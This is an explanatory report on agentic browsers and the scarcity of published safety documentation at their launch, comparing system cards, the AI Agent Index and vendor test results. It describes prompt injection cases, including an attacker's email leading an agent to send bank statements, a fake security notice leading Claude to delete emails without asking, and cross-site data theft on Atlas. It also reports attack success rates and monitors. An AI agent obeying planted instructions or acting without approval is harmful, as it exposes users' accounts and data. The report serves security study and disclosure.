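# Agentic browsers launched with little published safety documentation

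## Agentic browsers and the documents that describe their risks

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension whose AI can act on web pages for the user as well as summarise them. It opens tabs, clicks buttons, fills in forms and places orders, often in accounts the user is already signed in to. Google showed an early one, Project Mariner, in December 2024, and within a year Perplexity, The Browser Company, Opera and OpenAI had released their own.

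AI developers customarily describe the risks of such a product in a system card, a published report on a particular AI system's risks, tests, results and safeguards. Many agentic browsers launched without one. Their makers instead published announcements, help pages and security notices, which were all that readers had to go on if they wanted to know how the agent behaved under attack. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what developers publish about their agents, has measured how common this gap is.

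A missing card shows only that a company did not publish a report. The company may have tested the agent for months, and the product may be secure. A published report does not guarantee security either. In January 2025, OpenAI published a candid report on an agent whose model still followed planted instructions in nearly a quarter of the tests.

### From chat sidebar to agent

Browsers had chatbots before they had agents. Microsoft built its Copilot chatbot into Edge, and Firefox lets users choose a chatbot. With this kind of sidebar chatbot, the browser sends the model some text from the page, the model answers, and the user decides what to do. A hostile page can corrupt the answer, but a person ordinarily still has to act on it before any money or email is sent. An agentic browser removes that step by carrying out the model's output as clicks or typing.

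OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had both a sidebar for everyone and a separate agent mode. OpenAI released the agent mode in preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, according to its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

Browsers vary considerably in how much they let an agent see and do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, examined seven browsers in late January and early February 2026 for their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. In the most restrictive designs, the browser gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. In most of the least restrictive, the agent seemed to operate the browser as a person would. The researchers rated Brave, Edge and Firefox as limited but safer, and Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Google's Gemini as powerful and riskier. They singled out Claude for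 Chrome, Anthropic's extension, for particular caution because an extension can insert its own code into the pages a user visits.

### Launches and closures

Five launches define the period. Google and OpenAI have since closed their products, and the other three were still receiving updates in the autumn of 2026.

- 11 December 2024: Google DeepMind announced Project Mariner, an experimental Chrome extension, and in May 2025 opened it to US subscribers of the AI Ultra plan. Google shut it down on 4 May 2026. According to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026), a notice on the landing page directed users to Gemini Agent.
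- 11 June 2025: The Browser Company released Dia as an invitation-only beta, and opened it to all users of recent Macs on 9 October. The software company Atlassian completed its purchase of The Browser Company later that month. Version 1.55.0 for Mac appears in Dia's *Release Log* (2026) under October 2026, and Cubbins (2026), in *Dia rolls out v1.54.0 for macOS and v1.3.0 for Windows*, reported a Windows update in the same month.
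- 9 July 2025: Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and made it free in October. Comet remains available, though the agent now costs extra: Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, reported in September that Perplexity had put browser control behind a system of paid credits. An iPhone update followed in October, as reported by Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*. On 30 November came news of a class action over whether Comet's browsing-history setting works, from Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*.
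- 30 September 2025: Opera gave the first users access to Opera Neon, a subscription browser; the date comes from same-day coverage, iGuRu.gr's *Opera Neon ο browser με AI agent* (2025). On 11 December the company dropped the invitation codes, in a post by Benavides García (2025), in *Opera Neon becomes available in public early access*, who put the original launch in October. The price was Opera's $19.90 a month. Neon was still gaining features in November 2026, among them a tool for building browser extensions by chat, according to AlternativeTo's *Opera now lets anyone build browser extensions by chatting with its AI* (2026).
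- 21 October 2025: OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac only, and closed it on 9 August 2026. On a help page, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company gave users about 30 days to export their data and pointed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

The two closures did not end the risk. Google and OpenAI both moved the browsing functions into other products.

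### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise last night's email and answer anything urgent". The browser sends this request to a language model, together with the developer's standing instructions and either the open page's text and structure or a screenshot of it. The model produces a next step, such as opening the mail site, and the browser carries it out. The user signed in last week, so the browser still holds the cookie that identifies the account. The agent therefore gets the same access to the mail site as the user, without anyone entering a password.

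The browser then returns the inbox page to the model, which chooses the next step, such as opening a message or going back to the inbox. This cycle repeats until the job is finished. The agent only has to read to produce the summary, but it writes the urgent replies in the owner's name. A careful developer therefore adds a confirmation step, where the agent must stop and get the user's approval before acting.

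Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI treats text on a page or in a message as an instruction. Anyone can send the user an email, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's own request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email. One message comes from an attacker, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. OpenAI compared the technique to phishing, with the model as the target instead of a person. The company trains its models to separate trusted from untrusted instructions, but described resistance to such attacks as a hard, open problem. In November 2025, it wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on a significant scale.

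OpenAI built several controls into Atlas, but each has limits when applied to the inbox task. In logged-out mode, the agent starts without access to the user's accounts, which protects them well but makes the task impossible. In "Watch Mode", the agent pauses on a sensitive site if the user leaves the tab, so the user has to watch the work they meant to hand over. Confirmation steps suit the replies better than the summary, since reading is not an action that calls for approval. OpenAI also advised users against broad orders, such as reviewing their email and taking whatever action is needed. That advice is sound, but being able to give such orders is much of what makes an agent attractive.

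The danger extends beyond the mailbox. For decades browsers have relied on the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing the content of another. (An origin is, roughly, a site's address.) If someone opens a malicious page in one tab and a bank in another, the policy stops the malicious page from accessing the bank's page and its cookies. The policy was not designed to restrict the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another.

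A hostile page that cannot read the bank's page directly may be able to get an agent with the user's access to read it and pass on the contents, and the browser will treat each step as the user's own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. They demonstrated cross-site data theft on Atlas in agent mode. They also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for such an attack if an injection succeeded, but they did not demonstrate a complete theft on those three. They gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

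A browser enforces the same-origin policy in code, so apart from bugs the rule holds on every page, but a model resists planted instructions only some of the time. To judge the risk, a user therefore needs to know how often the model fails, against which attacks and with which safeguards switched on.

### The kinds of document

Most users cannot measure such a rate themselves, so they depend on what others publish. Seven kinds of document are relevant, and they differ in who writes them and how much of the agent they cover.

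| Document | Who writes it, and when | What a reader can learn about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, usually at release | The risks considered, the tests of the system, the results and the safeguards |
| Model card | The company that trained the language model | How the model behaves without the product around it |
| Launch post | The developer, on release day | Features, price and availability, sometimes a list of safeguards |
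| Help page | The developer, with revisions as the product changes | How the settings work and what the user should avoid |
| Security bulletin | The developer, after someone finds a flaw | What one flaw exposed and whether a fix exists |
| Compliance certificate | An outside auditor | Whether the company's general controls over data and access meet a standard |
| Research paper | Academics or security firms, mostly after release | How particular versions performed in particular tests |

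The difference between a model card and a system card matters most for browsers. Opera, for example, builds on other companies' models. Such a model may have a thorough card, but that card will not cover the browser's permissions, the user's logins or the wording of a confirmation prompt. Testing those takes an agent-level evaluation, which is a safety test of the model, tools, permissions and interface together. Readers have to check what the developer tested, because a document's title is not a reliable guide. OpenAI used the words "system card" for its report on o3 and o4-mini, which are language models.

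Launch documentation means everything the developer had made public by the release date. The first users had nothing else to rely on, so even an excellent bulletin or paper published six months later may have come too late for them.

Some documents fall between these kinds. OpenAI's explainer on prompt injection goes well beyond a help page, covering training, automated monitors, a bug bounty and "thousands of hours" of red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). It is good evidence that OpenAI did safety work, but it gives no success rate for any attack, before or after the safeguards.

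### What a card for a browsing agent contains

OpenAI had published such rates ten months earlier for a different product. In January 2025 it released a research preview of Operator, an agent, along with the *Operator System Card*. According to OpenAI (2025), Operator looked at web pages in its own browser and typed, clicked and scrolled much as a person would. The card's figures are out of date because OpenAI replaced the underlying model that May, and they would not apply to a browser logged in to the user's everyday accounts anyway. The card is still a useful template because it describes a test for each risk and reports the results as numbers.

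OpenAI sorted the risks by their source. The user may ask for something harmful, such as help buying illegal drugs. Operator refused 97 per cent of such requests in an internal test set. The model may also make mistakes. OpenAI ran an early version, without safeguards, on 100 ordinary tasks and counted 13 errors that caused the user some nuisance. Five of these were hard to reverse or potentially serious, including an email sent to the wrong person. The main remedy was the confirmation step, which OpenAI tested on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for approval 92 per cent of the time.

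The model's weakest results were on prompt injection. Across 31 test scenarios, it followed the planted instruction 62 per cent of the time with no safeguards, 47 per cent when OpenAI added warnings to the model's standing instructions, and 23 per cent in the final version. OpenAI then added a separate monitor to watch the screen and pause the agent when something looked suspicious. On a set of 77 attempted injections, the monitor caught 99 per cent, and about one alarm in ten was false.

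There is some reason to doubt these numbers. OpenAI chose the scenarios and assessed the results itself, there were only 31 scenarios, and a monitor that catches nearly all of a fixed set of attacks may do much worse against an attacker who keeps trying new ones. Even so, outsiders could question the results. A researcher could ask why the final version still failed in 23 per cent of cases, and a cautious user could decide not to let an agent that skips one confirmation in twelve handle email unsupervised.

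When OpenAI moved Operator from a model based on GPT-4o to one based on o3 in May 2025, it also published an addendum to the o3 system card. The addendum again matched each risk with its safeguards. The monitor and confirmations were meant to protect against injected instructions, refusing the highest-risk tasks was meant to prevent mistakes, and compulsory Watch Mode on high-risk sites, such as email, was meant to address both.

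## How researchers measured the missing information

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Leon Staufer, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the work with colleagues from other universities, including MIT, Harvard and Stanford. The team reported the results at a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

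### Choosing and describing 30 agents

The researchers first used AI research tools to draw up a list of 95 candidates, then compared it with older lists of agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists the selection rules. A product had to pursue complex goals with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, and be able to change things outside the chat window. It also had to be publicly available, work with little setup, and serve general purposes.

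Finally, a product had to be significant. It qualified if it had at least 10,000 searches or at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer held a recognised position in the industry, such as membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that small and new developers may behave differently from the ones they studied.

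For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields, from price and legal owner to how the agent identifies itself to websites. Eight of the fields concern safety:

- guardrails, meaning built-in limits on harmful actions
- sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the user's system
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the results of the developer's safety evaluations
- testing by third parties
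- benchmark results, which are mostly scores for ability
- bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and other reporting channels
- known incidents and vulnerabilities

Seven authors did the annotation. Each completed particular fields for every agent, which helped keep the standard consistent across products. Another author reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements among the 1,350 fields by discussion. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to search for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand.

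The annotators used only public information, such as documentation, company blogs, help pages, demonstration videos and whatever a user could see in the product. They opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. An entry under "guardrails" therefore records what a developer described, which the team did not test.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* also assessed agents separately from their language models. Under its annotation guide, an evaluation of a model such as GPT-4o did not ordinarily count as an evaluation of an agent built on it. A good model card from OpenAI or Google therefore could not fill the empty fields for Opera Neon, which runs on other companies' models.

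On 12 December 2025, the team sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. About 23 per cent responded in some form, but the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. A company with a published test report could easily have had it added to the Index. But the four weeks included Christmas and New Year, so companies that ignored the email may just have been busy.

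### "None found" and "None"

The AI Agent Index uses "None found" when annotators searched and found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed an absence. Its entry for *Browser Use*, a tool that companies use to automate work on websites, lists "None" under user approval because the agent needs no approval for anything it does. The entry lists "None found" under safety evaluations, so Browser Use's engineers may have run evaluations without publishing the results, or they may have run none.

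Summaries of the results can easily lose this distinction. Staufer and colleagues gave "None" and "None found" the same colour in their overview chart. A University of Cambridge press release of 20 February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, described developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, but the Index was not built to find out which developers had any evidence to withhold.

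### The totals

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56 per cent. The safety fields make up less than a fifth of the Index but well over half of its 227 empty fields. Developers were much more likely to document an agent's cost and purpose.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
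| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |

Test results were even scarcer. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. They found published ability scores for nine.

In its press release, the University of Cambridge gave a different figure for browser agents, saying that 64 per cent of their safety information was missing, the highest share of any type. That figure came from the first version of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and seems to result from a labelling mistake. A chart caption in that version listed 67 of 104 fields as empty for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. But with eight fields per agent, the five browser agents have 40 fields and the 13 enterprise agents have 104, so the two labels must have been swapped. Correcting them gives 63 per cent for browser agents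 and 64 per cent for enterprise agents.

The conference paper has the labels in the right order, and its counts are slightly different. Its figure of 60 per cent is the one to use. The paper also no longer includes the claim that browsers were the worst documented type.

The researchers found agent-specific system cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google model that operates software through its on-screen interface. None of these is among the five browser agents.

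The count of four may be too high. In the sample entry for Claude Code, the evidence on safety evaluations is a section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a language model. A case study in the same paper describes only two systems as having a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the second has no entry of its own among the 30. The disagreement seems to be about whether a section about agents in a model's card is enough. The count for browsers is zero either way.

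Having its own system card helped ChatGPT Agent fill the safety fields, although Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry cites that card for the agent's training against prompt injection and for OpenAI's decision to switch off its memory at launch. OpenAI had also published tests of how well the agent followed its usage policies, how it responded to attempts to talk it out of them, and what help it might give with weapons or cyberattacks.

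### Comet and Opera Neon, field by field

Comet and Opera Neon each have four of the eight safety fields filled. The table condenses their entries in the AI Agent Index.

| Safety field | Comet | Opera Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Defences against prompt injection | Checks on prompts, pauses before purchases and downloads, a block on high-risk sites such as banks |
| Sandboxing | None found | A virtual machine in the cloud for one feature, Neon Make |
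| Risks evaluated | Prompt injection from web content | None found |
| Safety evaluations and results | None found | None found |
| Third-party testing | None found | None found |
| Benchmarks | None found | None found |
| Bug bounty or reporting channel | Yes | Yes |
| Known incidents | A hidden interface able to run commands on the user's computer; a prompt injection flaw found by Brave | A prompt injection flaw reported through Bugcrowd |

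Half of the fields in each browser's entry are empty, which is better than the average of 56 per cent for the whole Index. Neither entry contains any safety test results, but a reader would not know that from the count alone.

The filled fields are useful, but they don't show how well the safeguards work. A user can learn from the guardrails field that Neon should pause before a purchase, but not how often it fails to pause. OpenAI published that kind of figure for Operator. Comet's entry lists prompt injection as a risk that Perplexity evaluated but gives no success rate for any attack. A bug bounty gives researchers somewhere to report flaws, but it reveals little about how many remain.

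Neon's sandboxing field counts as filled, but it is especially easy to misread. It describes the virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the user's own computer) that Opera uses for Neon Make. Neon Do, the feature that clicks and types on web pages, runs inside the user's browser. Elsewhere in the same entry, the annotators described Neon's agent as working in a sandboxed browser environment, so it is hard to tell how isolated Neon Do is.

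The incidents field counts as filled only when an incident or concern has been reported, so an agent with no known problems is counted as missing safety information. Comet's field is filled partly because Brave, a rival browser maker, found a flaw and published it. Browser Use and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent are both listed as "None found", which counts as an empty field. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents, so up to 22 of the 135 empty fields may mean only that nobody had reported a problem.

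Safety evaluations and third-party testing are more useful fields for a prospective user than the total. Comet and Neon have no information in either.

### Five browser agents, three browsers

The figure of 60 per cent covers only five products, so each field is worth two and a half percentage points. If the annotators had found two or three fewer facts about those products, browser agents would have matched enterprise agents. The gap between browser and chat agents is six or seven fields, so a few corrections are less likely to close it.

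Of the five products, only ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Opera Neon are web browsers. The other two are ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop, made for desktop computers, and Alibaba's Mobile-Agent. Alibaba advertises Mobile-Agent's technology for phones, cars, televisions and PCs, according to the AI Agent Index's *Mobile-Agent* entry, but at the end of 2025 it was still mainly an open-source project for researchers and developers. Six of Mobile-Agent's eight safety fields are empty. One of the two filled fields is for benchmarks, and it lists scores for how well Mobile-Agent operates devices.

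If the website's entries match the data behind the paper, they can be used to estimate how much these two products raise the average. Comet, Neon and Mobile-Agent account for 14 of the 24 empty fields, which leaves ten for Atlas and UI-TARS-desktop. The two least documented agents in the whole Index, from Moonshot AI and Manus, had one field filled each, so every other agent had at least two filled and no more than six empty. Atlas would therefore have between four and six empty fields. Together, the three real browsers would have 12 to 14 of their 24 fields empty, or 50 to 58 per cent, so they were probably somewhat better documented than the headline figure suggests, although still worse than chat agents.

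The AI Agent Index website and the paper's charts list Browser Use as an enterprise agent, but the paper's passage on how independently agents work counts it as one of the five browser agents. Adding it to the browser group as a sixth member would raise the share of empty fields from 60 to about 63 per cent.

Dia does not appear in the Index or in its published list of candidates. Project Mariner was a candidate but did not make the final 30, and Claude for Chrome has no entry of its own. Finding out what their makers published means checking the documents for each product separately.

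Because the snapshot dates from 31 December 2025, the Index can also overstate how much documentation was available at launch. By then, Comet had been on sale for almost six months and Neon for three. Comet's entry includes BrowseSafe, a system for detecting prompt injection, but Perplexity's researchers described it in a paper that November, months after the browser's release in July.

The Index's most important limit, which it acknowledges, is that it relied on public sources and so may have missed evaluations that companies ran internally. An outside firm had audited Comet, for example, but the findings were not public when the Index closed, so "None found" was the right entry. The Index is strong evidence about what companies published. If specialists looking for a test result could not find one, an ordinary user choosing a browser was unlikely to find one either. The Index is weak evidence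 about what happened inside the companies, and it did not measure whether the products were secure.

### The first Index and the search for a later one

The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), recorded 33 fields of information for each of 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. It found a published safety policy for 13 systems, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. In the 2025 edition, five agents again had internal safety results, but out of 30. The share rose from 7.5 to 17 per cent only because the later edition covered fewer systems, so the rise may not mean that disclosure improved.

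The choice of agents probably explains much of that rise. More than a quarter of the systems in the first edition came from universities, while the second concentrated on prominent products, many from companies that already had safety teams. The team also kept only nine fields unchanged between the two editions. In the first, Casper and colleagues marked gaps as "None" or "Unknown", without the second edition's distinction between a failed search and a confirmed absence. The share of developers who replied fell from 36 per cent in the first edition to 23 per cent in the second. Staufer and colleagues attributed the drop to the loss of the academic groups, which had been keen to answer.

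There is even less to compare for browsers. Casper and colleagues included Project Mariner under an exception for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released to the public. Comet, Dia, Neon and Atlas all came out after their cut-off date.

In December 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. The index therefore does not cover the documents that browser makers published during 2026. Atlas, one of the three browsers in the index, shut down in August.

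## Prototypes and previews from large AI developers: Project Mariner, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

Google called Project Mariner a research prototype, Anthropic called Claude for Chrome a pilot, and OpenAI released Atlas's agent mode in preview. These provisional labels could justify publishing less safety documentation. A prototype changes often, so its test results soon go out of date. It also usually has few users, and the company may need them to find out how the agent fails. Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced its pilot, writing that internal tests cannot reproduce all the requests people make, the sites they visit and the attacks they encounter.

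This argument has some merit, since OpenAI's system card for Operator was out of date within four months. But OpenAI published that card even though Operator was also a research preview. Having few users limits the total harm, but an email that a prototype sends to the wrong person can do as much harm as one sent by a finished product. The label is therefore a better excuse for a short or provisional report than for having no test results.

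### Project Mariner as an experiment

Google announced Mariner in a long post about its new language model. The post, *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Hassabis (2024), gave one measured result for the agent, a score of 83.5 per cent on WebVoyager, which measures how often an agent finishes tasks on real websites. The score does not measure what the agent does when a page contains planted instructions.

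Hassabis also said that Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, where the user could see it, and that it asked for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as a purchase. Slashdot's *Google Unveils Project Mariner* (2024), a summary of the day's press coverage, reported that the agent could not complete purchases, accept cookies or agree to terms of service. It was unclear how far Mariner could go towards buying something, but the accounts could both be right if the user had to complete the purchase.

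Hassabis wrote that Google was "working to ensure" that the model put the user's instructions ahead of those planted through prompt injection, but his next sentence described the defence as already working: "This prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts". Google gave no figures to show which description was more accurate. The post mentioned an internal review committee, automated red-teaming and "extensive risk assessments", which is decent evidence that Google did safety work on its prototypes, but it included none of the findings.

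At this stage the prototype argument was fairly strong. Only testers whom Google trusted could use Mariner, and Google may have briefed them privately.

### Mariner on sale

Google gave US subscribers to its $249.99-a-month AI Ultra plan access to Mariner from 20 May 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Sundar Pichai at Google I/O 2025*. That day, Google's chief executive still called Mariner an "early research prototype" (Pichai, 2025, *Google I/O 2025*).

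Since December, the product had gained the ability to work on up to ten tasks at once, in browsers running on virtual machines. A user could also show it a task once and have it plan similar ones. It was no longer restricted to the active tab, and a user could not watch ten tasks as closely as one tab. The virtual machines had the advantage of keeping the agent away from the files on the user's own computer.

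Google DeepMind's product page, *Project Mariner*, showed the agent working in users' personal accounts. In one example, it found a furniture order in an email inbox and then looked for someone on Taskrabbit to assemble the item. In another, it took a family recipe from Google Drive and put the missing ingredients in an Instacart basket. In both cases, the agent read private material and then acted on an outside website, so a successful prompt injection could have sent that material elsewhere. The page's safety section was a single sentence, in which Google DeepMind recognised its responsibility and aimed "to prioritize safety and security in all our efforts". The company told users they could stop the agent and take over, but it did not repeat the December assurance about confirming purchases.

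Google DeepMind published research on this kind of attack the same day. Its blog post (Google DeepMind, 2025) described training Gemini on a large set of realistic injections, which made attacks succeed less often without much effect on ordinary tasks. The accompanying paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), explained how the company tested Gemini models that could use tools to reach a user's data. Mariner ran on Gemini, so it probably benefited from the training. But the tests covered the model without Mariner's browser or confirmation steps. They showed subscribers that Google knew how to measure the problem, but not how Mariner performed.

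The model cards for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 were unlikely to cover Project Mariner, since Google defines such cards as a source of "essential information on Gemini models". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated 11 days before Mariner went on sale, Google put off its detailed technical report until the 2.5 models were generally available. In that report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the section on Gemini as an agent was about Deep Research, which browses the web to answer questions.

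### A card for the model inside Mariner

The closest thing to a card for Mariner appeared in October 2025, when Google released a model specialised in operating browsers. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) states that versions of this model had been powering Mariner and refers readers to a "System Card". That document is titled *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a more accurate name because the card describes a model that other developers can build into their products and does not name Mariner.

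In the card, Google DeepMind identified three risks: deliberate misuse, including prompt injection; mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button with irreversible results; and the release of harmful or sensitive information. It trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions. A separate monitor blocks actions that Google prohibits and requires approval for payments, messages and access to health or financial records. Developers may not bypass this approval where Google's terms require it.

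There are no safety results, however. Google DeepMind wrote that results from some internal evaluations "are listed below", but only descriptions of risks and safeguards follow. Otherwise, it relied on its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model on which it based this one. It also exempted the newer model from its Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for assessing severe risks, because the model could control only browsers and mobile interfaces.

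Google documented the model's abilities much better than its safety. It reported a WebVoyager score of 88.9 per cent from the official leaderboard and 79.9 per cent from a run by the company Browserbase. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), a companion document, set out the prompts and methods because such results depend on the agent's environment and instructions. That dependence also weakens the card's section on safety. If a different test setup can move an ability score by nine points, safety results for a general model are a poor guide to the same model operating a browser.

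### Google's account of security in Chrome

Google disclosed more about the design of its next browser agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), by a member of Chrome's security team, explains the defences one by one. Google published it on 8 December 2025, while the agent features in Chrome were still in preview.

In Chrome, one Gemini model reads the page and proposes a step, and a second model checks whether the step serves the user's stated goal. The second model receives only a description of the proposed step, not the page's text, so instructions planted in the page cannot reach it directly. It can veto the step and make the first model plan again.

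Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component with no access to web content chooses the sites on both lists. If the user asks for help with email, the bank's site should not be on either list, so a planted instruction could not send the agent there for an account balance. This restores some of the separation that the same-origin policy normally keeps between sites. Parker said Google had so far built only a simpler version, which tracks the sites where the agent may act.

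Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, Chrome checks the address against a fixed list and asks the user to confirm. The step for purchases and messages is less strict. The agent "will try to pause" first, which depends partly on a model recognising that the agent is about to buy or send something.

Google built a system that generates hostile websites and attacks its Chrome agent with them. Its engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change they make, but Parker did not publish the rate. Google may have had a similar figure for Mariner. It did offer researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

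### Claude for Chrome and its published failure rates

Anthropic had already published such figures for its own browser agent in August 2025. In the blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it offered the extension to 1,000 Max plan subscribers chosen from a waiting list. It has since published two more sets of results.

| Published | Test | Attack success with no safeguards, or with earlier ones | With newer safeguards |
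|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four types of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Attacks by professional testers against Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | The same attacks against Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

In one of the August cases, an email disguised as a security notice led Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. The new safeguards stopped that attack. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, where Claude skips most requests for approval. The pilot version asked by default before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Its failure rate was therefore probably lower, but Anthropic gave no figure for the default mode.

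The August figure of 11.2 per cent does not correspond to any whole number of cases out of 123, so Anthropic may have run the cases several times and averaged the results. The post did not give the size of the browser-specific set. Five successful attacks out of 14 would produce 35.7 per cent, and if the set was that small, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in five.

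Because Anthropic had published figures, readers could at least dispute them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic also took precautions, blocking financial sites and advising testers to avoid any site with legal, medical or other sensitive information.

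The post was still only a partial substitute for a system card. Anthropic published rates only for prompt injection, while OpenAI's system card for Operator also covered mistakes, skipped confirmations and harmful requests.

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and changed the test. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts at each test environment. The original safeguards had halved the attacks' success rate in August. Against the new attacker, they reduced it only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8 to 10.7 per cent for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, according to the chart Anthropic published with the post. The improved safeguards brought the rate down to between 1.4 and 2.4 per cent for all four models in the chart.

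These percentages count attempts, and a persistent attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since successes are likely to cluster in a few weak spots, but a low rate per attempt can still be misleading. Anthropic wrote that a 1 per cent rate "still represents meaningful risk".

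The figures mattered more in 2026, when Anthropic released the extension on every paid plan and let Claude approve its own actions by default, subject to an automatic check. Anthropic reported new results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. It retired its earlier test because no attack succeeded against its newest models, although it had tested them in Claude Cowork, another of its agents. The new test used harder attacks, and Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent on the November test. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading, but the harder attacks probably explain most of the difference.

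With the 2026 safeguards, no attack succeeded against three of the newer models, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against a fourth, Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on one set of attacks, and Opus 4.5's results show how much the success rate can rise when professionals write better attacks. A reader with only the November figure could not have known this.

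### Atlas and the card for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with help pages and a blog post that contained no test results. On prompt injection, OpenAI referred readers to the card for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a terminal for running code. That agent worked on what OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) called "its own computer" and asked the user to log in to websites when necessary.

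The reference led to a detailed report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July. In one set of tests in the visual browser, the agent ignored planted instructions 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions were meant to steal data, it resisted 78 per cent of the time if the data was already in the conversation and 67 per cent if it would have had to fetch the data. The version of Operator running on o3 had resisted slightly more often in both cases, at 80 and 75 per cent. OpenAI noted that these tests covered only the model's behaviour, so its monitors and confirmation steps might have stopped some of the attacks that the model did not resist.

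ChatGPT agent did better at asking for confirmation. It asked for approval before 91 per cent of relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. It also asked before practically all payments, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages. In eight manual tests designed to make it share sensitive data by mistake, it never shared any without approval.

It is less clear how much of this applied to Atlas. The most important difference was that ChatGPT agent used a remote browser, while the agent in Atlas worked in the user's own browser, where the user might already be signed in to dozens of sites. Unless the user chose logged-out mode, an attacker could reach more from the start.

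In July, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that an attack could not extract anything from it. But Atlas had ChatGPT's memory built in, along with optional "browser memories" that kept details from the sites a user visited. Users could view and archive these memories, or block ChatGPT from seeing particular sites. In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged "new risks" from an agent with access to logged-in sites and browsing history, but did not say whether the agent could read the memories or, if it could, what had replaced the July safeguard.

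Other changes made Atlas safer than the product described in the July card. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications on the computer. The card was therefore good evidence about the model's weaknesses at the time, but much weaker evidence about Atlas, which had different permissions and access to different data. An evaluation of Atlas's agent could have repeated the same three injection tests in a logged-in browser.

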